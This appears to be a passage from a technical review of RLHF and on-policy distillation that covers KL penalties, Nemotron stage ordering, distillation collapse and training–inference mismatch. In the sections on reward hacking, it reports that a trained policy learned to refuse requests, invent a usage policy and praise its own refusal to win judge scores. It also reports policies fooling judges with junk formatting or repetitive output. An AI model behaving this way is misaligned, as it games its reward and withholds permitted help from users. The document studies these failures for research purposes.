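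Three results are very little evidence for a trend. They can fall in six orders, so a perfect increase would arise by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation as statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but no ordering of three results can reach that level. They also fit a curve with three adjustable constants to the three points. They acknowledge that such a curve must pass through all three, but still use it to recommend keeping $\beta$ below about 1.08.

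Their measurements don't support the mechanism they propose either. They argue that conservative training lowers entropy, so the policy produces a narrower range of responses and reaches the reward models' blind spots sooner. But the three models had almost the same entropy before reinforcement learning, between 0.81 and 0.82. During reinforcement learning, the most conservative model gained a little entropy and the least conservative lost a little. The paper's conclusion also refers to responses moving outside the reward models' training data, but the most conservative model's responses were slightly closer to that data than the others'.

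In the mathematical argument, the proposition states that entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases, but the proof in the appendix derives the opposite, that entropy never falls. Neither is true in general. In the two-answer example, entropy rises and then falls as $\beta$ increases. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy nearly always gives the second answer, and the entropy is below 0.01. At $\beta = 0.5$ the probabilities are nearly even and the entropy is 0.69. For very large $\beta$ the entropy approaches 0.33, the reference model's entropy. The proof fails because its formula for entropy leaves out the reference model's probabilities.

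A more serious problem is that the measure of damage divides by the starting proxy reward, which is arbitrary. Suppose the proxy rises by half a point while accuracy rises from 60 to 66 per cent. If the proxy started at 2.0, the final gap is $1.25 - 1.10 = 0.15$. If it started at 0.02, the same changes give $26 - 1.10 = 24.9$. Adding a constant to every score would change the estimated damage more than a hundredfold without affecting how the policy trains.

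The swing to about −3 million in the least conservative model's curve, mentioned earlier, shows how badly this can go wrong. The tiny number in the denominator is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so a first measured accuracy of exactly zero and a later one of about 36 per cent would produce this swing. The worst-looking point on the chart would then mark an improvement in accuracy. A proxy reward that started near zero and then fell could also produce the swing, and the published results don't show which happened.

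Sahoo and colleagues also misread the sign of the gap. By their definition, a negative gap means that the proxy has risen less than accuracy, but they describe the gap as mostly negative and conclude that the proxy overestimates true performance. The gap can also be negative before training starts. If the proxy starts below zero, its normalised value is −1 and accuracy's is +1, so the gap starts at −2.

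Even a sound measure couldn't have isolated the effect of conservative training in this experiment, because the penalty during reinforcement learning also scaled with $\beta$. The most conservative model trained with a base penalty nearly eight times that of the least conservative one. The three areas therefore provide very little evidence about whether conservative training reduces or worsens reward hacking.

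### Exploits that stay close to the reference

There is better evidence that staying close to a reference doesn't always prevent hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller judges on its scores and used them to train ordinary instruction-tuned models with GRPO. When the small judge scored responses without reasoning first, the policy's training reward kept rising while the gold judge's score fell. Liu and colleagues tried KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and all led to similar reward hacking.

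The KL formula helps explain how this can happen, because a policy can stay fairly close to the reference model in KL while always doing something the reference did only rarely. Suppose the reference would produce some kind of exploit once in every 1,000 responses. A policy that always produces that kind of exploit, but is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence from the reference of only $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.69, which is less than one point on the judge's scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which averages the penalty over the tokens of a response, so their penalty would have been even smaller.

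The penalty works much better against text that the original model would almost never write. In the GSM8K experiment, the policy without a penalty fooled the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. If the original model would produce one such string with probability $e^{-200}$, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 200, and even at $\beta = 0.05$ the total penalty is 10. This may be why the penalty prevented the collapse in the GSM8K experiment but made no difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It should stop gibberish more easily than flattery, padding or a confident claim to have met every requirement, because the original model already writes those three sometimes.

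In the same study, Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a small judge that reasoned before scoring. The policy learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request broke, and then add an assessment praising its own refusal. Much stronger judges scored these fluent responses highly, including the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard. On that benchmark's creative writing prompts, the policy won about 90 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main experiments had no KL penalty, so this result doesn't show that a penalty would have failed against this exploit. But instruction-tuned models often refuse a request and give a reason, so a weak penalty probably wouldn't have reduced the policy's reward much.

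Some researchers try to restrict the direction of a policy's updates rather than its distance from the reference model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to updates that raise the proxy reward in directions unrelated to the real task. Its method substantially delayed hacking by keeping updates aligned with directions taken from clean training.

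Others use the reference model to correct the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) presents CALIF, a method for tasks where a program checks whether a response obeys an instruction. Such a check can reward a poor response that obeys the instruction, so CALIF calibrates the reward using the reference model's probabilities. CALIF still reduced reward hacking when the researchers set the KL coefficient to zero, which removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model but still left that model in use for calibrating the reward.

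## Changing the order of training and distilling the preference gains

A KL penalty is meant to limit the harm RLHF does during training. Another approach is to allow some harm and order the training stages so that a later one repairs it. NVIDIA did this with its Nemotron models. In 2026, one of its teams also trained preferences into a separate copy of the model and transferred the gains to the main model by on-policy distillation.

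### RLHF first, in the middle or last

NVIDIA has published three models, each trained with its stages in a different order. All three first went through SFT on text written by other models, and most of the stages other than RLHF used verifiable rewards.

| Model | Stages after SFT |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, December 2025 | RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, code, software engineering |
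| Nemotron-Cascade 2, March 2026 | Instruction following, mixed tasks, on-policy distillation, RLHF, long documents, code, software engineering |
| Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 | 21 task environments at once, software engineering, RLHF |

Wang and colleagues originally ran RLHF after mathematics and code training, but moved it to the front of Nemotron-Cascade because it made the model less repetitive and better at reasoning. Mathematics training then started from a higher score and needed fewer steps. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues moved RLHF to the middle. They think the best order depends on the model, and choose one that limits how much each stage reduces the gains from the others.

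*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, puts RLHF last among the reinforcement learning stages, to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality. But the first stage also used the preference reward model throughout, alongside the verifiable rewards.

The reports also disagree about training one domain at a time. Wang and colleagues found that later stages rarely harmed skills learned earlier. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on a single environment caused severe regressions elsewhere, while training on all of them together gave stable gains. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a compromise that trains three kinds of task together in one stage and the rest separately.

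None of the reports gives scores for the same model trained in two orders. The closest comparison is between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano, which share a pretrained model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the benchmark, and Nano scored 67.7. Their fine-tuning data also differed, so the order of the stages may account for little of the gap.

### The conflict with instruction following

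The main reason for the change between the two Cascade models was a conflict between giving answers people prefer and following instructions exactly. The table shows two scores for each of the first system's three models after SFT, after RLHF and after the instruction-following stage.

| Model | IFEval: SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Arena-Hard: SFT | RLHF | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
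| 8B, thinking only | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 |
| 8B, thinking on or off | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| 14B, thinking only | 68.6 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 |

RLHF lowered IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points. Instruction training then raised them well above their original level, but lowered Arena-Hard scores by two to four points.

Besides the reward model's bias toward pleasing answers, Wang and colleagues blame an overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's prompts. The overlap may matter a lot, because both 8-billion-parameter models improved slightly during RLHF on IFBench, a test with a different set of checkable instructions. RLHF may have taught the models to treat IFEval-style requests as ordinary chat without making them worse at following instructions in general. However, their IFBench scores were only in the low twenties, so the scores had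 less room to fall.

The repair stage had to preserve the preference gains. For the thinking-only models, Wang and colleagues used the combined reward described earlier, in which the reward model ranks only the responses that the program accepts. For the model with two modes, they ran instruction training only with thinking turned off. The skill carried over to thinking mode, where the model scored 85.3 on IFEval. They got much worse results when they ran instruction training before RLHF.

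Yang and colleagues nevertheless chose that order for the second system, because the side effects had changed. Instruction training still lowered Arena-Hard scores, but RLHF with the new generative reward model hardly affected instruction following. In both systems, the stage that did more damage to the other's skill came first, and the second stage repaired that damage. Putting instruction training first also let them drop the reward model from that stage and gave them a strong instruction-following checkpoint to use later as a teacher.

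The model scored 83.1 on IFBench after instruction training, and the finished model scored 82.9 after RLHF and five other stages. Distillation from the instruction-following teacher came just before RLHF and may have helped preserve the score.

The new order is also why the second system ran RLHF only in thinking mode. Mixing in prompts with thinking turned off made training converge better and slightly raised some scores, but it reduced instruction following by more than the team could recover. The first system could use an even mixture of the two modes because its instruction training came after RLHF.

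### How the distillation stage works

Careful ordering didn't stop scores from rising and falling between stages. Yang and colleagues found that some training with verifiable rewards shortened reasoning traces and lowered mathematics performance, while RLHF could still weaken instruction following somewhat. They therefore added multi-domain on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which the model learns from several of its own earlier checkpoints. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other models distilled from several teachers in this way.

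Nemotron-Cascade 2 had three main teachers, all descended from one SFT checkpoint. The mathematics teacher was that checkpoint itself, because its mathematics was already strong. The preference teacher was a copy of it after RLHF. The third teacher came from the stages for instruction following and mixed tasks. Training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a prompt and selects the teacher for its domain.
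2. The student writes a response.
3. For each token in the response, the software looks up the probability that the teacher would have given it, after the same preceding text.
4. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities becomes the token's advantage.
5. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

In symbols, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

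$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the student generates "however" at a point where it assigns that word a probability of 0.10 and the teacher assigns it 0.30. The advantage is $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.10 \approx 1.10$, so the student becomes more likely to generate "however" there. If the teacher assigned it 0.02, the advantage would be about −1.61. If both models assigned it the same probability, the advantage would be zero.

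NVIDIA then corrects for slight differences between the probabilities computed by the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. It multiplies each advantage by the training software's probability divided by the generating software's. If the generating software had given "however" a probability of 0.11, the ratio would be 0.91 and the advantage would shrink to 1.00. NVIDIA ignores tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 2.

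MOPD's advantage is the negative of the K1 estimate of KL divergence, with the teacher in place of the reference model. MOPD therefore amounts to RLHF without a reward, leaving only a KL penalty that pulls the student towards the teacher. Developers can also add a reward, as the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) does with a weighted reward term in the advantage.

### What it gained over RLHF

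Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model with MOPD and with RLHF, and tested both on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| MOPD | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

MOPD scored about five points higher than RLHF on hard prompts and matched it on creative writing, in a third of the steps. It probably used an even smaller share of the responses, about 27,000 compared with 328,000, because at NVIDIA's stated settings each MOPD step used 512 responses and each RLHF step used 2,048. MOPD was probably more efficient because it gives each token its own advantage, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same one.

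But these totals leave out the RLHF run that produced the preference teacher. A developer who wants only the preference gains would have to do both runs, so MOPD makes more sense as a way to combine those gains with other skills. Yang and colleagues also don't report the teacher's own Arena-Hard scores, which would show how much of its improvement reached the student.

The main model also still went through RLHF, for about 30 steps after distillation. The finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, though some of that further gain may have come from the stages after RLHF.

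### The teacher has to survive RLHF

NVIDIA trained its preference teacher with RLHF directly from the SFT checkpoint, the same step at which ByteDance's distilled model had problems. Distillation doesn't make that step more stable, but if the teacher collapses, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and the main model is undamaged. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller separation, in which human preference, safety, mathematics, code and other skills each had a specialist model before distillation combined them at a scale of 250 billion parameters.

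A teacher that doesn't collapse may still have learned the reward model's mistakes. If RLHF has brought the teacher to the optimal policy for its reward model, distillation trains the student toward that same policy.

In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, the original model gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.10, and RLHF at $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 0.451. A student that starts as the original model would get an advantage of $\ln(0.451/0.10) = 1.51$ for that answer and $\ln(0.549/0.90) = -0.49$ for the other. The gap between them is 2, the one-point difference in reward divided by $\beta$. If the reward model was wrong about that difference, the student learns the full error. Real teachers don't fully reach the optimum, so their students would learn a weaker version of the error.

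A teacher may also pass on habits outside its speciality. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines how all of a teacher's abilities transfer, inside and outside its main domain, and cites work in which updates from different teachers conflicted. NVIDIA chooses the teacher by prompt, which should keep the preference teacher from being used on mathematics, but a chat prompt can still contain a word limit that this teacher has learned to ignore.

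### How on-policy distillation collapses

On-policy distillation can fail even with a sound teacher. Usually, responses grow until nearly all of them hit the length limit, which is the opposite of ByteDance's failure. The experiments on this failure mostly used mathematics problems, with the teacher's probabilities as the only reward.

*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in all three of its student-teacher pairs. Accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 steps, almost every response began to hit the length limit, many of them repeating the same text, and accuracy dropped sharply. Repeated tokens made up roughly 30 per cent of the output after the collapse, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of other tokens. Each update therefore encouraged more repetition, which left more repeated tokens for the next update to reinforce.

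Repetition can receive a high advantage because the teacher scores only the next token. Once a sentence has appeared five times, a sixth is a likely continuation, even for a teacher that would never have started the loop. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher keeps assigning high probability to the output of a student stuck in a loop.

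Penalizing each token for all the disagreement that follows it would discourage such loops, but it would also make training much noisier. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case variance of the update grows with the fourth power of response length under that method, and with the square when each token is penalized only for its own disagreement. For a response ten times as long, the worst-case variance is 10,000 times as high under the first method and 100 times as high under the second.

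A more mundane cause is that the student and teacher use different special markers to end a response. A pretrained model's end marker often differs from that of a model trained for chat. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, distilled a chat-trained Qwen3-4B into the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B. At first, the student gave its own end marker a probability of about 0.8. If the teacher gave that marker a probability of 0.001 and its own marker 0.95, the student's marker would get an advantage of $\ln(0.001/0.8) = -6.7$. The student couldn't learn the teacher's marker instead, because it gave that marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and almost never sampled it. The student's probability of stopping fell nearly to zero.

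Telling the software to accept either marker didn't help, since the student still lost advantage for using its own. Adding up the probabilities of all the end markers before comparing the models greatly reduced the growth in length for Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In the example, this correction changes the advantage to $\ln(0.951/0.8) = +0.17$. With a fourth family, K2-Horizon, responses from a pretrained student grew to the limit again late in training even with the correction, so mismatched markers can't be the whole explanation.

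*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the collapse as reward hacking, with the teacher as an unintended reward model. Cui and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B. By the end, 99.4 per cent of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. The teacher's figures were 2.1 per cent and zero. Even before training, the student responses that the teacher scored highest were unusually long and repetitive. Yang, Yu and colleagues found mismatched end markers in the same pair of models, so the markers may account for part of what Cui and colleagues attribute to the teacher's preferences.

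### Which fixes worked

The scores below are averages on each study's own mathematics tests, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | On-policy distillation | 28.0 |
| | With a KL penalty towards the starting student | 29.7 |
| | With the penalty and correct solutions mixed in | 35.7 |
| Fu and colleagues | On-policy distillation | 36.4 |
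| | Ignoring problematic special tokens | 40.7 |
| | Comparing the teacher's most likely tokens at each position | 41.7 |
| Cui and colleagues | On-policy distillation | 10.2 |
| | Ignoring responses that hit the length limit | 13.2 |
| | Starting from a student that had gone through SFT | 16.4 |

The KL penalty alone helped little. Also mixing in correct solutions helped much more, but Luo and colleagues didn't test the solutions without the penalty. Plain SFT on the study's data scored 31.9, higher than on-policy distillation alone, so the added solutions may have helped partly by restoring ordinary supervised training.

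In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, most of the improvement came from ignoring special tokens. These include end markers and tags that the two models split differently, so simple tokenization mismatches had probably caused much of the trouble. *SimpleOPD* (2026) proposes the same fix, together with a KL penalty, after responses became longer and repetitive in larger models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

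*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SFT on a teacher's responses before on-policy distillation also rescued failing runs. It attributes the failures partly to students and teachers that reason in different styles. The warm-up requires extra training, and *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that merging the teachers to form the starting student can work better. Cui and colleagues used a student already fine-tuned by someone else, so some of that student's lead in the table comes from a better starting point.

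Distilled reasoning models may be fairly safe to use as students if the teacher has the same origin. Cui and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a teacher that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, close to the teacher's 39.3, and none of the responses were severely repetitive. NVIDIA also used teachers and a student with a shared origin, and its main precaution was to raise the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps, when gradients were largest.

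Cui and colleagues' method of ranking the student's responses by the teacher's advantage could serve as a test before training that takes little compute. In mathematics, a developer can immediately check whether the top-ranked responses are correct. With a preference teacher, the developer needs people or a second judge with different faults to check them. This is because ignoring cut-off responses removes endless loops but not flattering responses that finish within the length limit.

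## Whether distillation itself causes the instability

ByteDance's *Balanced Actor Initialization* reports that RLHF on distilled reasoning models collapsed early and that merging prevented the collapse, while Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report about 800 stable steps with no merging and no KL penalty. Distillation therefore isn't enough by itself to make RLHF collapse, but it could still make a collapse more likely when something else is wrong.

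The table compares these results with those of the main studies that used verifiable rewards. The last three rows come from *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained each model in both BF16 and FP16, two number formats that round differently.

| Study | Starting model | Distillation | Algorithm | Reward | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
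| *Balanced Actor Initialization* | Seed-MoE, 25B | "Extensive"; amount not reported | PPO | Preference | Not reported | Length collapsed in the first steps; merging prevented it |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | About 8 million reasoning traces | GRPO | Preference | None | Stable for about 800 steps |
| *Ring-lite* | Mixture of experts, 16.8B; Qwen2.5, 7B | 1 to 9 passes | GRPO | Verifiable | 0.001 | Reward collapsed sooner after more passes |
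| He and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | About 800,000 samples, 2 or 3 passes | GRPO | Verifiable | None | Improved over 2,700 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Same | GRPO | Verifiable | 0.0001, with resets | Improved over eight successive runs |
| Qi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Same | GRPO | Verifiable | None | Collapsed in BF16, stable in FP16 |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | GRPO, corrected | Verifiable | None | Collapsed in BF16, stable in FP16 |
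| Qi and colleagues | OctoThinker-3B | None, but extra pretraining on reasoning text | GRPO | Verifiable | None | Unstable in BF16, stable in FP16 |

### What differed between ByteDance and NVIDIA

NVIDIA's result is meaningful partly because it distilled its models heavily, on about 8 million mathematics, code and science traces from DeepSeek-R1 and its successor R1-0528. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on roughly 1.6 to 2.4 million samples, counting repeats. ByteDance doesn't give a figure, so we can't tell whether its distillation was heavier or lighter than NVIDIA's.

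NVIDIA's traces were also varied, with about eight different solutions per mathematics problem in the first fine-tuning stage and about twelve in the second. A model trained on many solutions to a problem should be less likely to memorise one of them than a model trained on the same trace on every pass. "Heavy distillation" can mean a large volume of text or a lot of repetition, and the two may have different effects.

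The training set-ups also differed in many ways.

| | ByteDance | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Built from the distilled model | Built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| Algorithm | PPO with a critic | GRPO, no critic |
| Updates per batch | 8 | 1 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Prompts | Not described | From the reward model's own training data, without mathematics or competitive programming |
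| Text scored | Not stated | Final answer, unless the reasoning was unfinished |
| Policy | Mixture of experts, about 2.5B active parameters | Dense, 8B and 14B |

ByteDance's policy shortened its responses almost at once, so the cause must have acted within a few dozen updates. Several of these differences could have acted that quickly. The critic may have estimated the value of half-written responses poorly, the reward model may have given higher scores to short answers or short reasoning traces from the start, or the prompts may have been unlike the reward model's training data.

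Architecture is a weaker explanation for the instability. The chat scores of NVIDIA's later Nemotron-Cascade 2, a distilled mixture-of-experts model, rose during RLHF runs of up to 160 steps, although those runs used a KL penalty.

Smaller weight changes do not seem to explain why NVIDIA avoided collapse. The optimiser that both companies used moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. Ten of ByteDance's steps contain 80 updates, which could move a weight by up to about 0.00008. NVIDIA's 800 updates could move one by up to 0.0016, twenty times as far. Real movements are smaller because successive updates partly cancel, but if distilled weights were brittle in general, NVIDIA's training should have moved them far enough to cause a collapse.

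ByteDance's comparison is still some evidence that the weights mattered, because its merged and unmerged runs otherwise used the same set-up, except possibly for the reward model and any reference model. The simplest explanation for both companies' results is that the collapse needed both distilled weights and some fault in ByteDance's set-up. Merging would then have prevented the collapse by changing the weights, and NVIDIA would have avoided it because its set-up lacked the fault.

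NVIDIA's evidence is also limited, because the runs it treats as stable may have collapsed later. In their comparison of stabilisers, Wang and colleagues describe even the checkpoints trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model as the best ones "before collapse". If that wording is accurate, those runs eventually failed too. They lasted at least 500 or 600 steps, so the contrast with a collapse in the first few steps still holds.

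### Whether more distillation brings earlier collapse

The epoch experiment in *Ring-lite* is the best evidence that distillation contributes to the instability, because it varied the number of training passes within one pipeline. The pattern held in both a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, so architecture doesn't explain it.

But every model in the experiment had made at least one pass over the teacher's traces, and none had trained on the same number of tokens of other text instead. The result therefore can't separate the effect of imitating a teacher from the effect of fine-tuning too long on any text. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can reduce the number of passes without giving up distillation.

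The rewards were also verifiable. In the Ring-lite runs, reward fell and stayed down, whereas ByteDance's reward recovered but response length did not. A learned reward could make extra passes more harmful, because a policy with little variety has fewer ways to move away from an exploit, or less harmful, because tied rewards would be rarer. The experiment is good evidence that repeated passes can make a model a worse starting point for training on verifiable rewards, but weak evidence about their effect on RLHF.

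### When the sampling and training software disagree

Reinforcement learning can also collapse because of the training–inference mismatch, which is unrelated to distillation. Most developers generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

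Rounding errors are fairly large in BF16, the usual format for training. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 three times and rounds to BF16 after each addition, the result is still 1. If it adds the three small numbers together first, it gets 1.009, which rounds to 1.0078. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token.

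These differences bias the updates. Write $\pi$ for the training software's probabilities, $\mu$ for the sampling software's and $A$ for the advantage. The intended and actual updates are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Suppose two words are equally good at some point in a response, and either would lead to an advantage of +1. Training should not favour either one. But suppose that, because of rounding, the sampling software picks the first word 52 per cent of the time while the training software gives it a probability of 0.50. The average push on that word's logit is then $0.52 - 0.50 = 0.02$ instead of zero, so the word becomes more common.

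Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out that training meant to use samples from the current model therefore uses samples from a slightly different distribution. PPO and GRPO don't necessarily detect this, because the ratio they clip often compares the training software's new probability with its old one. NVIDIA's single update per batch keeps that ratio at exactly 1 but doesn't remove the mismatch between the sampling software's probabilities and the training software's.

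Long responses make the problem worse. If the two programs' probabilities differed by 0.1 per cent on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a whole response would differ by a factor of 1.6 after 500 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. Real errors partly cancel, but Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch for whole responses still grew with length in BF16, and that it was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

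A longer response is also more likely to contain a token to which the sampling and training software give very different probabilities. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that severe mismatch on a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse. The sampling software might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training software gave it 0.01, although the average difference on the other tokens was only about 0.001. If one token in 100,000 were mismatched this badly, 0.5 per cent of 500-token responses would contain one, compared with 18 per cent of 20,000-token responses. Distillation teaches a model to write long traces, so it could raise the risk of collapse without making the weights brittle.

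In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. A tiny numerical difference between the sampling and training programs can change which experts it picks, and the two programs then do quite different calculations. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that this amplifies the original discrepancy. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the router's choices during sampling and reused them during training, which prevented collapse in their experiments.

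Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference between the two architectures. In a dense model, the discrepancies were small and looked like ordinary rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model most were equally small, but a few were very large, and they became more extreme as the programs chose different experts in more layers. If $p$ is the training software's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the ratio of their probabilities is

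$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. The same numerical error therefore distorts updates much more when the token is less probable.

Multiplying each token's update by this ratio would remove the bias at that token, but a few very large ratios can then dominate training. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that full correction raised their bound on the noise more than twentyfold. Most methods therefore cap the ratio or discard the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

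### What the measurements show

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group at ByteDance, described the problem in *When Speed Kills Stability*, published five days before *Balanced Actor Initialization*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, to reason with tools. Four GRPO runs learned steadily for a while, then the gradient norm exploded and reward collapsed. This happened even with one update per batch, so stale samples weren't the whole cause, and none of the usual fixes worked. The group later narrowed its claims to what each run could support, but the failures still show that reinforcement learning can collapse without earlier distillation.

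The clearest test of the mismatch is *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which compares vLLM, a widely used sampling program, with custom sampling software that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training software. All runs used verifiable mathematics rewards. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run began to fail after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the custom software, the reward rose to 0.753.

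The dense Qwen3-1.7B also failed under GRPO with vLLM. In one version, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero. With exact sampling, reward stayed around 0.93, and two more random seeds showed the same difference. The early fall and partial recovery resemble ByteDance's reward hockey stick, though they took hundreds of steps. The usual KL estimates looked normal for most of the initial fall, so a developer watching only those would have missed the problem.

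The most relevant result for distilled models comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With GRPO in BF16, accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. In FP16, training was stable and accuracy approached 100 per cent. The BF16 and FP16 runs started from the same distilled weights.

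They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model from which DeepSeek made that distilled model. It collapsed in BF16 after about 600 steps and remained stable in FP16. This is the closest the literature comes to comparing the same model with and without distillation, and the two versions behaved alike. However, the training setups also differed. The undistilled model trained on different problems, with a partial correction for the mismatch and with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

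The evidence on whether mismatch causes instability is mixed. In *Relax* (2026), reusing the router's choices reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38 per cent, but the reward curve didn't change. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) attributes growing mismatch in mixture-of-experts models to updates that credit the wrong tokens, which would make the mismatch partly a symptom. The exact-sampling experiments show that mismatch can cause collapse, but not that it causes every collapse in which it appears.

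A mismatch between the sampling and training policies probably doesn't explain ByteDance's instability. Collapses caused by mismatch usually came after more than a hundred steps, whereas ByteDance's responses shrank within the first few. ByteDance plotted the divergence between the two policies only for merged runs. The same curve for the unmerged run would help settle the question.

The mismatch also does not easily explain the Ring-lite results. Models trained for more passes were more confident, so by Yu and colleagues' formula a given numerical error should have distorted their updates less, yet they collapsed sooner. The mismatch could still explain this if the extra passes made the errors larger. That is conceivable because *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the weights training has reached. Measuring the mismatch in one model before and after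 distillation would test this with little compute, because it requires no reinforcement learning.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would start from one dense pretrained model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tune it in two ways. One version would learn from a teacher's reasoning traces. The other would train on the same number of tokens of human-written solutions and conversations, with the same number of passes. Both would then go through RLHF with a weak reward model and, separately, with a strong one. NVIDIA's 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models would suit this well. The competing explanations predict different results:

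| If collapse requires | Distilled, weak reward model | Distilled, strong reward model | Not distilled, weak reward model | Not distilled, strong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only distillation | Collapse | Collapse | Stable | Stable |
| Only a weak reward model | Collapse | Stable | Collapse | Stable |
| Both | Collapse | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Neither | Collapse possible | Collapse possible | Collapse possible | Collapse possible |

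NVIDIA's result makes the first row unlikely. Researchers would need to use FP16 or exact sampling throughout, because distilled models write longer responses and would otherwise have more mismatch. They should also use the same prompts, score only the final answer and leave out the KL penalty. The runs would need to last about 1,000 steps, since NVIDIA's runs with a weak reward model stayed usable for hundreds of steps before they collapsed.

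Each combination needs about five runs. If all five distilled runs collapsed and none of the other five did, chance would produce that split only once in 252 times. With three runs of each, it would be once in 20. The researchers should repeat the fine-tuning as well as the RLHF, because five runs from one distilled checkpoint might all collapse only because that checkpoint was bad. They should also define collapse in advance, using accuracy on hard problems as well as response length.

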